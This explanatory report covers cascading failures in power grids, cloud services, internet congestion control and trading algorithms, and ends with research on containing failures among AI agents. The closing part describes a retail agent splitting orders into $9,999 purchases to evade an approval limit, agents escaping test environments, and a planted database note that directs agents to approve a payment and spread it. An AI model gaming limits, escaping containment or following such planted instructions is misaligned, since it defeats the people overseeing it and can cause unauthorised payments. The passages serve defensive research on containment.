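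The two control systems were each sensible but worked badly together. The utility's controls repeatedly tried to restore a line, causing another voltage dip each time, and the data centres' controls counted the dips and disconnected after a set number. Data centres could allow more dips before disconnecting, or stagger their settings so that they did not all disconnect together. A utility could make fewer attempts to restore a line, but outages would then last longer after faults that would have cleared by themselves. NERC asked utilities to consider sensitive loads when they set these controls.

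The loss did little harm. Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 107% of normal, and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitors. But NERC warned that planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not of so much demand.

### The second wave, July 2026

On 22 July 2026 it happened again, on more than twice the scale. PJM, the regional grid operator, called this loss the largest it had ever experienced. It had also recorded a loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025.

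At 7:56 a.m. a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its metal sleeve. Dominion, the local utility, suspects that badly tightened bolts made the sleeve overheat. Dominion's preliminary findings, which appear alongside PJM's own presentation, *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), show that there were no misoperations and that relays cleared the original fault, and the fault on every failed attempt to restore the line, within two or three cycles, or up to a twentieth of a second.

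According to Dominion's timeline, the line tripped at 7:56:09, and a first attempt to restore it failed immediately. Two more attempts failed at 7:56:25 and 7:56:30. By 7:56:33, 2,970 MW of data centres had moved to backup power. The pattern looks much like the three-dip counter of 2024, but PJM has said only that the likely cause was how data centres ride through voltage dips.

According to PJM, the loss of so much demand raised the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 MW of data centres to disconnect. This was the same kind of feedback as in Spain, except that consumers left the grid instead of generators. In Virginia, the disconnections ended with this second wave. Some capacitors disconnected automatically on high voltage, nearby generators absorbed reactive power, and operators switched in two reactors within about three minutes. The data centres returned to the grid within half an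 hour.

The preliminary figures are slightly inconsistent. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM gives a total of about 3,800 MW, and its measured demand fell by 3,779 MW. Some sites may have reconnected before others disconnected. PJM's lowest reading is also timestamped almost a minute before Dominion's second wave, so the clocks or the sampling may differ.

Frequency peaked at a harmless 60.092 Hz, and PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, when its standard allows 30. The size of the loss is more worrying than its effect. A routine fault on one line in Virginia had removed the demand without warning to the operators. The demand lost was more than four-fifths of Denholm and colleagues' figure for the largest loss of generation that planners prepared for in the Eastern Interconnection.

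Load shedding doesn't help when data centres disconnect together, because the grid already has too little demand. Operators have to reduce generation and absorb reactive power instead. Smaller grids are less able to withstand such sudden drops in demand. *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026) reports more than 25 incidents in Texas in which the grid lost between 100 and 450 MW of large computing loads.

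Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that the data centres were disconnecting too early and compared them with the first generations of solar and wind plants. PJM had adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019, six years before FERC approved a binding standard.

### What binds data centres today

On 4 May 2026, before the larger Virginia event, NERC had issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. An earlier alert had shown that utilities generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads, the regulators' term for data centres, cryptocurrency mines and similar sites. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out seven "essential actions" for transmission companies, planners and grid operators:

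1. Collect detailed data on how each site behaves, including its backup power and protection settings.
2. Study what happens if many sites reduce their demand together.
3. Repeat the studies when a site grows, changes its settings or takes on a different use.
4. Test new sites before they enter service, if possible with voltage 10% above and below normal.
5. Prevent ordinary faults from interrupting supply to the sites, and work with their owners on ride-through.
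6. Install recorders that capture how the sites respond to disturbances.
7. Set up direct communication between grid operators and the sites.

Nobody has to carry out these actions, despite their name. Companies that received the alert had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but NERC cannot fine them for doing nothing more. The fifth action's target of no lost load also has a significant gap, because it excludes reductions that customers make themselves, which is how the load disappeared in Virginia. For those reductions, utilities only have to work with the owners "where possible".

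FERC made the timetable compulsory on 16 July 2026, six days before the 3,800 MW loss. Its order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), requires NERC to file a first set of standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. The order places no duty on data centres, and it lets NERC decide what the standards should contain and how large a site must be before they apply.

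NERC then put three draft standards out for comment until 18 September, as NERC (2026) announced. Henry (2026), in *August 2026 NERC Update*, summarises them:

- **CLO-001** covers connection, studies and the data that owners must supply, including settings that affect tripping and ride-through. Owners would have to update the data at least every 13 months.
- **CLO-002** would require sites to share operating data and follow instructions from grid operators.
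- **CLO-003** would require disturbance recorders and a process for setting the sites' protection.

None of the three drafts sets a minimum for ride-through. The drafting team chose to start with processes that utilities already use for other equipment and leave technical limits for later. This makes the December deadline easier to meet, but a data centre could comply with all three and still disconnect from the grid after three dips in a minute, as long as it had reported that setting.

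NERC's specialists have drafted a white paper proposing a national minimum for voltage, based on rules proposed in Texas, and a minimum speed for sites to return to the grid after a fault. PJM expects ride-through limits to enter a standard in 2027.

A standard can bind data centres only if NERC can register their owners, which NERC could not do until now. NERC (2026) proposed two new categories, one for owners and one for operators. NERC asked FERC on 21 October 2026 to approve them, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026). A registered company that breaks a standard could face a penalty of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day.

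| Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Acknowledging and answering the May alert | Was compulsory for the utilities and grid operators that received it |
| Carrying out the seven essential actions | Voluntary |
| FERC's deadlines of 31 December 2026 and 1 March 2027 | Binding on NERC |
| Registration of data-centre owners and operators | Filed with FERC on 21 October 2026 |
| CLO-001, CLO-002 and CLO-003 | Drafts, which need FERC's approval to become binding |
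| Minimum ride-through for data centres | Still to be written, expected in 2027 |

The size threshold may matter as much as the limits. In May NERC was considering sites of 20 MW and above, but the August draft raised this to 50 MW, with a connection of at least 100 kilovolts. Wilson and colleagues note that the 1,500 MW lost in July 2024 was spread over 60 connection points, an average of 25 MW each. One site can have several connection points, so many of those data centres may still be large enough to register. Smaller sites could keep their present settings, and a group of them with the same settings can disconnect as suddenly as one large site.

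## Circuit breakers, rate limits and isolation in software and automated trading

Computer networks can also collapse under overload. A congested router discards the packets it cannot store, and the computers that sent them send them again, so congestion creates more traffic. Fairhurst (2017), in *Network Transport Circuit Breakers*, recalls that persistent congestion on the internet of the 1980s starved some connections of capacity.

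The remedy, introduced in 1988, was to build congestion control into TCP, the protocol that carried most internet traffic. A TCP sender raises its rate gradually while its packets arrive and cuts it, typically by half, when some go missing. It reacts within about one round trip, the time a packet takes to reach the other end and a reply takes to return. No central computer controls the senders, so the method works only if most of them follow it. Engineers later built other safeguards for online services, where one program depends on many others.

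### Breakers, buckets, priorities and cells

A software circuit breaker is a program that stops calls to a failing component and lets them resume after a test. As in an electrical switch, "closed" means that traffic can pass:

| State | What happens to calls | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All go through | Too many fail, for example half of the last 20 |
| Open | All fail at once, without reaching the component | A set time passes, for example 30 seconds |
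| Half-open | A few test calls go through | The breaker closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail |

While the breaker is open, the caller doesn't wait for answers and the load on the failing component falls. The caller can use a fallback, such as a stored answer. *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), also recommends this for AI agents. Partial failures are harder to handle. Suppose one of a database's ten parts fails, so 10% of calls fail. A breaker that opens at a 10% failure rate also cuts off the nine healthy parts, while one that opens at 50% never opens.

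A rate limit caps how many requests a program may make in a given time. The usual method is a token bucket. The bucket holds up to *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and a request that finds the bucket empty must wait or fail. In *t* seconds a client can therefore make at most:

requests = *b* + *r* × *t*

With *b* = 200 and *r* = 100, a client that has been idle can send 200 requests at once, but no more than 1,200 in ten seconds. Limiting each client does not cap the total, so twenty clients that each keep to 50 requests a second can still overload a service that handles 750.

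An overloaded service can also drop low-priority requests first. An online shop might refuse requests for product recommendations so it can keep taking payments. Someone has to rank the requests beforehand, and the service has to refuse the low-priority ones before doing much work on them.

The last device is isolation. Suppose a program has 100 workers and calls three other services. If one service becomes slow, all 100 workers may get stuck waiting for it. If the program reserves a separate pool of workers for each service, say 40, 30 and 30, the slow service can hold up only its own pool. Engineers can apply the same idea to a whole service by running several complete copies, called cells, each with its own servers and database, and assigning each customer to one cell. With ten equal cells, a fault inside one affects a tenth of the customers. But each cell needs its own spare capacity,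 and a faulty update sent to every cell at once can still stop them all.

### How retries double the traffic

Suppose a service can handle 750 requests a second and receives 800 new ones each second. Refusing the excess uses none of its capacity, and clients retry each failed request up to three times, waiting one second before each retry. In the first second, 50 requests fail. In the next, 850 attempts arrive and 100 fail, and in the third, 900 arrive and 150 fail.

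The growth slows as some requests run out of retries. If *p* is the share of attempts that fail, then 800 × *p* requests a second reach a second attempt, 800 × *p*² a third and 800 × *p*³ a fourth:

attempts = 800 × (1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³)

The total settles at 1,500 attempts a second, where *p* = 0.5. The service handles 750 of them, so half fail, which matches this value of *p*.

A request is lost only if all four of its attempts fail, which happens to one in sixteen, or 50 a second. The service was already 50 requests a second short before any retries, so the retries do not increase the number of customers it serves. They nearly double the traffic and make half of the customers try more than once. If the service instead refuses 50 new requests a second and clients do not retry them, the other 750 succeed at the first attempt.

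Clients can also retry more carefully. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery*, written for AI agents, recommends exponential backoff with jitter and a retry budget. Backoff lengthens the wait after each failure, say from one second to two and then four. Jitter adds a random amount so that clients do not all return together. Both help after a short interruption, but in the example they only postpone the retries, and the long-run total remains 1,500 attempts a second. A budget that limits retries to 10% of new requests reduces the total to at most 880.

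### Overload that outlasts its cause

In that example the overload clears soon after new requests fall below 750 a second, because refusing a request uses no capacity. But failed requests often do use capacity, for example when a server spends time on an answer that arrives after the client has given up.

Suppose each failed attempt takes half as much capacity as a successful one. Only 700 new requests arrive each second, so the service normally handles them all. Then, for one second, 900 arrive:

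| Second | New requests | Retries | Total attempts | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 600 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 4 | 700 | 900 | 1,600 | 0 |

By the seventh second the service receives 2,800 attempts a second and completes none, although new requests have long been back to the normal 700 a second, which it could handle without the retries. Waiting does not help, because the service cannot complete any requests until the total falls below 1,500 attempts a second. With four attempts per request, new requests would have to drop below 375 a second, about half the normal level. If clients stopped retrying, the service could immediately handle all 700 again.

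*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this a metastable failure. A trigger (here the burst) starts the overload, and a sustaining effect (here the retries) keeps it going after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021) thought the paper was important but overstated its novelty, since control engineers and operations researchers already knew about such problems.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55% of cases engineers recovered by shedding load directly, such as by throttling or dropping requests, and in others they restarted servers to clear the queues. The outages commonly lasted four to ten hours. The percentages are rough because public reports mostly cover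 severe outages, and the researchers sometimes had to infer what sustained a failure from sparse descriptions.

Huang and colleagues also explain that companies accept the risk because a cache, a store of recent answers, is a cheap way to serve more requests. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache handles 90% of them. This works well until the cache fails and all 3,000 requests reach the database. If the database then answers too slowly to refill the cache, the overload continues.

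Outside observers can't easily tell how close a service is to this point, because it may run normally until a large enough trigger arrives. In 2021 Bronson and colleagues considered protection against unknown metastable failures an open problem. Researchers have since worked on predicting them. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulators and test versions of a service to find the conditions in which the service is vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simpler model for the same purpose.

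### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted many online services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a detailed timeline in Pacific time.

The trigger was a timing error in the software that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Three independent copies of a program apply updates to the address list. One copy was running late and overwrote a new list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. From 11:48 p.m. the database had no address, so programs could not connect to it. Having three copies did not prevent the failure because they all worked on the same list.

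Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but customers still could not start new virtual servers. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must regularly renew a "lease" on each one, and many leases had expired during the outage. When the system tried to renew them all, there were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the description of a metastable failure because it continued after engineers had removed the trigger.

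AWS had no established recovery procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., nearly two hours after the repair, engineers throttled incoming work and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied their queues. All leases were back by 5:28 a.m. The delayed work then overloaded the system that gives new servers their network settings, and full recovery took until the afternoon.

The other devices had mixed results:

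- **Isolation.** Virtual servers that were already running kept working, because they did not need a lease to continue. But some customers of Redshift, another database, could not log in anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because its software relied on an identity service in Virginia.
- **Automatic removal of faulty equipment.** Health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed. The resulting load slowed the checks themselves, and automatic controls took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched these controls off at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors.
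- **Bypassing a failed component.** AWS's support site could bypass an account system that stopped responding. During the outage the account system did respond, but with invalid data that locked legitimate users out.
- **Priorities.** Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, delayed background jobs so that it could answer calls from users who were waiting.

Throttling worked, but only after engineers had diagnosed the problem and decided to use it. AWS published times but no request counts, so outsiders cannot calculate how much load the engineers had to shed. The company promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, to slow incoming work when queues grow, and to test the recovery process that had failed.

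These are one company's engineering decisions. AWS also publishes its outage summaries under its own commitment, which covers events that affect customers broadly and significantly.

### The internet standard on circuit breakers

Some internet traffic does not use TCP's congestion control. Video calls, and tunnels that carry many users' traffic in one stream, may keep sending at the same rate while a link is overloaded. In March 2017 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, addressed this problem in Fairhurst's RFC 8084. The document describes a circuit breaker as a last resort for when congestion control is missing or has not worked.

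One meter counts the packets that enter a path and another counts those that leave it. Suppose 10,000 packets enter in each ten-second period and 8,700 leave, a loss of 13%. A breaker that trips after three successive periods with more than 10% loss would act after 30 seconds. Fairhurst gives both of these settings as examples. The main requirements are:

- **Measurement.** The period must be longer than congestion control needs to react, so that the breaker does not cut off traffic that is already slowing down.
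- **Trigger.** The designer must define a threshold for excessive congestion and an interval for judging it. Brief or light congestion must not trip the breaker.
- **Reaction.** The breaker should normally stop all the traffic that contributed to the congestion. If it only reduces the traffic, it should cut it to a tenth or less, and it must cut again if the congestion continues.
- **Reset.** The cut must last at least as long as the triggering interval. Usually a person restores the traffic. An automatic reset must not be immediate, and should not happen while there are signs of congestion.
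- **Record.** The operator should log each trip and the measurements that led to it.

Heavy congestion can also cause reports from the far meter to be lost. Repeated loss should trip the breaker if the reports travel along the same path as the traffic, but not if they travel separately, because a broken reporting link would then cut off healthy traffic. The breaker also needs protection from forged reports, which an attacker could use to shut down someone else's connection.

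RFC 8084 is a "Best Current Practice", and the Internet Engineering Task Force has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. An auditor could easily find a missing threshold or log, but the document requires designers to choose a threshold without specifying its value, so breakers that trip at 5% and 50% packet loss could both comply.

### Binding duties on trading algorithms

Financial regulators require similar devices by law. Trading programs can send orders far faster than people can review them. *Market Access*, published by FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, notes that the damage from an error can spread quickly and be hard to limit.

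The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the detailed duties in the European Union. The SEC, the US federal securities regulator, introduced the older American rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and the rule's text is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011).

| | European Union | United States |
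|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Brokers and dealers with access to an exchange or similar trading system |
| Limits before an order goes out | Price, value and volume | Price and size, credit or capital, and a check for duplicates |
| Message limit | Required | Not named in the rule |
| Repeated execution | The system stops after a set number until a designated person re-enables it | Not named in the rule |
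| Kill function | The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately | Not named in the rule |
| Testing and review | Tests before use and after substantial updates, and a yearly stress test | A review of the controls at least once a year |
| Who signs | Senior management approves a yearly report | The chief executive certifies compliance every year |

The EU's message limit is a rate limit on the orders, changes and cancellations a firm sends to an exchange. The rule on repeated execution works like a circuit breaker without a half-open state, because a person decides when trading resumes. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so that the kill function is usable. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have policies on their members' controls and kill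 functions, and on suspending a member's access.

European firms must test a new trading algorithm away from the live market and, before using it, set limits on its orders, its positions and the number of exchanges it can reach. Every year they must also stress-test their systems with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the past six months, and with twice their highest trading volume over the same period. Monitoring alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.

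Both rules also require a broker that lets customers trade through its connection to apply its own limits to their orders and keep control of those limits. In the EU, this applies even if the customer also has controls, so a faulty customer system cannot disable the broker's final check.

Firms choose most of the limits themselves. American controls must be "reasonably designed", and the EU regulation sets no maximum order size. A single number would make little sense for both a small broker and a large bank. But this means a firm can have every required control and still set the limits too high to stop anything.

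### How supervisors check the controls

Supervisors therefore examine whether limits exist and how firms chose them. In Europe, each firm writes a self-assessment report every year. Its internal auditors, if it has any, review the report, and the firm must correct any deficiencies. National authorities can examine these documents and inspect the firm.

Those authorities and ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reviewed firms' controls in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. Most firms had them, but according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), practices differed and were "not always robust". ESMA (2026) asks firms to assess themselves against each article of the regulation, to test their controls before use, after major changes and after any event that casts doubt on them, and to count how often each control is triggered. It describes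 the briefing as non-binding.

ESMA distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader but let them proceed, from hard blocks, which stop the order. A trader must not be able to get around a hard block, for example by splitting the order into smaller pieces. ESMA also wants limits on the total across orders. Suppose an algorithm should buy 100,000 shares in 100 orders of 1,000 each, but a programming error makes it send 300 orders. Each one passes a limit of 5,000 shares per order, yet the firm buys three times as much as it intended. A check on the running total would stop the algorithm after the hundredth order.

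FINRA examines brokers in the United States and publishes the faults it finds. Its *Market Access Rule* lists limits that were unreasonable for the firm's business, order types that bypassed the controls, and annual reviews that firms could not document. Some firms monitored each connection separately and missed excessive messaging by a customer who used several. For example, a customer with five connections, each limited to 500 messages a second, could send 2,500 a second without breaching any limit. FINRA recommends testing whether hard blocks trigger when an order exceeds the limit.

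Trading algorithms that use AI fall under the same EU rules. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change. The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk, so its strictest duties do not apply.

The EU regulation requires each firm to test its own systems, including under stressed market conditions. It does not require a joint test in which many firms' algorithms react to one another, or define a disturbance that the market as a whole must withstand. A firm's stress test at twice its own peak volume therefore doesn't show what would happen if hundreds of firms reached twice their peaks at the same time.

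## Proposals and experiments for containing failures among AI agents

A software circuit breaker opens when calls fail, and a rate limit acts when there are too many calls. But an AI agent can return a fluent but wrong answer in a call that succeeds, so no breaker opens. Researchers have therefore begun to study how failures spread among agents and what else could stop them.

### Four ways a failure spreads

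The most familiar way failures spread is by overloading a shared service, which retries make worse. Velida's *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* describes a small assistant that answers questions about health data and retries when the commercial language model it depends on refuses a request. Each attempt resends the whole conversation, so ten attempts can use ten times as many tokens, the fragments of text that such services charge for.

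A failure can also spread when one agent accepts another's wrong output as true. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) imagine a manufacturer with four agents. The forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent books overtime, and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks. A true message can also cause a failure if the receiving agent misunderstands it. In another example, an agent that monitors a city's power network reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally, which overloads the substation again.

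Hostile instructions can spread the same way. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, describe attackers who plant text in a web page or shared database, where an agent reads it and follows it as a legitimate order. For example, an attacker might plant a note in a supplier database that instructs agents to approve a payment and copy the note into their reports. Any agent that reads such a report could then do the same.

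Finally, many copies of one model can make the same mistake without exchanging any messages. Reid and colleagues give the example of five fraud-detection agents, all built on one model that misclassifies a particular phrase. When fraudsters start using the phrase, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. If each agent missed 10% of fraud schemes independently, all five would miss only one scheme in 100,000, but if they all miss the same schemes, that rises to one in ten. Using models from different suppliers helps only partly, because their training data overlap.

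Overload soon shows up as errors, delays and long queues, but a misread chart, a planted instruction or a shared blind spot may leave no such sign. Isolation also has limits. Separating the five fraud-detection agents would change nothing, because the error never passed between them.

### An insulated market for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the most ambitious proposal. They expect that specialised agents could trade skills and so together reach artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do, even if no single agent has it. Safety methods that deal with one model at a time could miss this, so the researchers want agents to buy and sell services in a market whose rules limit what can spread. They intend the design for a large future network, not for today's agents.

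The market would be separated from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved gateways, and people would check their code, payments and messages before these took effect in the real world. Full insulation would make the market much less useful, so Tomašev and colleagues prefer a barrier with a few monitored openings. They admit that any opening could leak, and that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments.

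The market would also have barriers between agents inside it. For instance, an agent that runs code could not directly call one that has access to data, and would have to send its request through a slow, monitored gateway.

Circuit breakers would respond to warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. Mild measures would raise the price of transactions, or limit the request rate, for particular agents or one part of the market. The most severe measure would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after analysis had identified the problem and, if necessary, the operators had contained it.

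Halting an agent is harder if it has delegated work. If an agent that plans trips has hired one agent to book flights and another to book hotels, stopping the planner leaves the other two running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every delegated task, so that a halt can reach all of them, and to provide a safe way to restart the work if the halt was a mistake.

Fees would discourage overload before a breaker had to trip. An agent that adds text to a shared database might pay a high fee if 95% of the text duplicates existing entries, and a low fee if the text is new and verifiable. A tiny tax on each interaction would make flooding other agents with requests expensive.

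Nobody has tested this design as a whole. The description of the breakers gives no thresholds and does not define which activity is essential. Tomašev and colleagues recommend prototypes in narrow settings first. Owners would also need a reason to make their agents safe, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive than competitors without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more.

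The design relies on several layers of defence whose failures are largely unrelated, which is hard to ensure when AI systems do some of the checking. An automated judge that runs on the same model as the agent it assesses may share that agent's blind spots. Under the proposal, independent bodies would supply the judges, but two such bodies could still build their judges on the same model.

### Guidance for an organisation's own agents

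Reid and colleagues deal with a more manageable case, in which one organisation configures and deploys all the agents. Even then, they write, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." In one example, a retailer has an agent that keeps products in stock and another that limits the cash tied up in inventory. When the second agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Neither agent has malfunctioned or been attacked, but the limit no longer works. ESMA warned of the same trick among traders.

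The Gradient Institute's report helps organisations identify and analyse such failures, but does not propose treatments. It recommends simulations, then tests that gradually expose the system to real consequences, because testing agents one at a time cannot show how they will behave as a group.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, gives more practical advice. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists cascading failures among ten risks. It names a real incident for six of them but none for cascading failures, which may mean that well-documented cases were still rare.

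OWASP's guidance on cascades tells developers to assume that any component can fail. According to Velida, who quotes it, the main measures are to:

- isolate agents and give them as few permissions as possible
- issue short-lived credentials for each task
- have a separate policy engine approve or refuse actions
- check high-risk outputs before passing them on
- throttle or pause agents when commands spread unusually fast

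Velida tried to apply this guidance to the health-data assistant. One line of code from a Microsoft library added time limits, retries with growing delays, and a breaker that opens when 10% of calls in a 30-second window fail. A gateway outside the assistant's code limited it to 100 calls a minute, even if the model's reasoning went wrong. But the assistant had no automatic check of its answers, no separate policy engine and no fresh credential for each action.

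In this case, overload protection came ready-made, but most of the protection against wrong or hostile content did not. Velida finds that acceptable for a single-user project but considers a policy engine critical where agents can call other agents.

### How far one error travels

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single error in small teams of agents built on six common frameworks and counted how many agents adopted it. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the error, and making one agent a reviewer did not reliably stop it.

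How fast an error spread depended on how the agents were connected. In a chain, it advanced one agent at a time. Where all the agents saw each other's messages, it spread almost at once. In teams built around a coordinator, the extent of the spread depended on where the error began. In the LangGraph framework, an error that began with the coordinator reached 100% of the team, while one that began with an ordinary worker had an infection rate of 9.7%. With CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

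Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model much like those for infectious diseases. If an agent reads messages from *k* agents that have already adopted the error, its chance of adopting it in the next round is:

chance = 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

Here β is the chance of picking up the error from one other agent. For teams in which everyone reads everyone else's messages, the best fit was β = 0.37. One misled colleague therefore gives a 37% chance of adoption, and three give 75%. The model also has a recovery rate, δ, which was only 0.025 per round in these teams. An error tends to grow at first if:

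β × ρ > δ

The quantity ρ measures how densely the agents are connected. In a team of five where each agent reads all the others, ρ is 4 and the left side is 1.48, about 60 times the recovery rate. Xie and colleagues treat this rule only as a rough guide. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, yet an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

The result of 100% in five frameworks is close to a worst case, because the researchers put the error into an agent's own instructions, which it normally follows. When they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the team's final product in most settings, but a claim that appeared to have official approval usually did.

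The kind of fault matters as well. In Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, a single Claude model worked through a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the previous result, to imitate a chain of agents. The researchers introduced five kinds of fault, 30 times each. They then repeated the test with the same sums presented as a loan application:

| Fault | Correct final result, arithmetic | Correct final result, loan application |
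|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | 100% | 70% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% | 40% |
| The context contains corrupted information | 0% | 0% |
| Two results conflict | 0% | 0% |
| The agent acts too early | 0% | 0% |

When a tool fails, the model can do the sum by hand, but nothing prompts it to recalculate when its notes contain a wrong number. For the last three faults, retrying repeated the error and delayed its detection. The pattern was nearly the same in three Claude models of different strength.

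Errors also spread further in longer chains. Excluding tool failures, an error at the first stage corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a chain of three and 4.67 in a chain of seven. Chen and colleagues caution that this growth is partly a result of their design, because each stage calculates with the previous stage's result.

Stronger models do not necessarily resist such errors. In *AIRLOCK*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) corrupted one booking in a calendar that agents used to prepare meeting rooms. They tested six combinations of models, including recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In every run with the corrupted booking, the agent that read it relied on it. But the booking was plausible, and a person with only that calendar would probably have done the same.

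### Comparing an output with something trusted

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could catch errors in the chain by itself. At the faulty stage, they gave it the correct result of the previous stage and told it to correct anything inconsistent. It recovered from 67% of the faults other than failed tools. With the same instruction but not the correct result, it recovered from 8%, no better than the ordinary setups.

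Containment therefore depended mostly on the trusted value, and hardly at all on the model's own ability to notice an error. Few real systems have the right answer available at every stage, but they may have something to compare with, such as a bank balance or last year's sales. In the manufacturer's case, comparing the forecast of 105,000 units with the previous quarter would have shown that it was unlikely.

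Xie and colleagues built a defence on this principle. Their program sits between the agents, splits each message into individual claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the program returns it to the sender with the evidence and holds the message until it is rewritten.

Other claims are uncertain, and the program handles them in one of three modes. The fast mode labels them unverified and forwards them. The balanced mode uses a knowledge base to look up those from influential agents, and the strict mode looks up all of them.

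The researchers tested the program on three frameworks, with false claims that were either plain or disguised as official or urgent messages. They compared it with agents that reviewed their own work, with a tool called AGrail that checks whole messages, and with a guard that checks which agent hands work to which:

| Defence | Final product free of the error | Also usable | Tokens per usable product | Time |
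|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
| Fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| Handover guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |

AGrail and the handover guard score fairly well in the first column, but they often kept the error out by disrupting the work. The fast mode gives most of the benefit, while the strict mode protects another 5% of the products but uses 2.7 times as many tokens. All three modes did worse on LangGraph, where a false claim disguised as an urgent security fix still got through in 23% of runs.

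Detecting an error was of little use without the power to stop it. When the researchers removed the strict mode's ability to block or send back messages, only 3.1% of final products were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence. Stopping an error late also left more contaminated work. In one test, a correction at the second step left one round, and a correction at the sixth step left almost four.

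The researchers built the knowledge base themselves for these tests. An organisation using the method would have to keep its own knowledge base accurate, because a false entry would cause the program to accept errors it is supposed to block.

### Isolating only the agents that used bad data

A message filter acts on an error before the next agent reads it. Airlock, which Zhan and colleagues built, handles errors that other agents have already used. By then it is too late to stop only the agent that made the error, and stopping every agent discards work the error did not affect.

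On each computer, a control program handles all messages between agents and all their actions on the outside world. It records which task read which data. An agent that delegates a task can pass on only permissions that it has itself. When an alert marks an output as faulty, Airlock follows the records forward to every task that used the output, directly or through another agent, and contains those tasks in one of two ways:

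- **Full quarantine** pauses all the affected tasks and holds back their outputs.
- **The optimised cut** looks for the cheapest set of restrictions that keeps bad data away from protected actions. An affected assistant might go on answering questions but lose its permission to switch lamps.

A restriction is useful only if it arrives in time, so the optimised cut counts one only if:

current time + 0.05 s + control delay < time of the action

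With Airlock's default control delay of 0.4 seconds, a restriction can stop a command due in one second, but not one due in 0.3 seconds. Because data keep moving while the restrictions take effect, Airlock can block more than necessary at first. It lifts the extra blocks only after the computers have confirmed the restrictions and their records are up to date.

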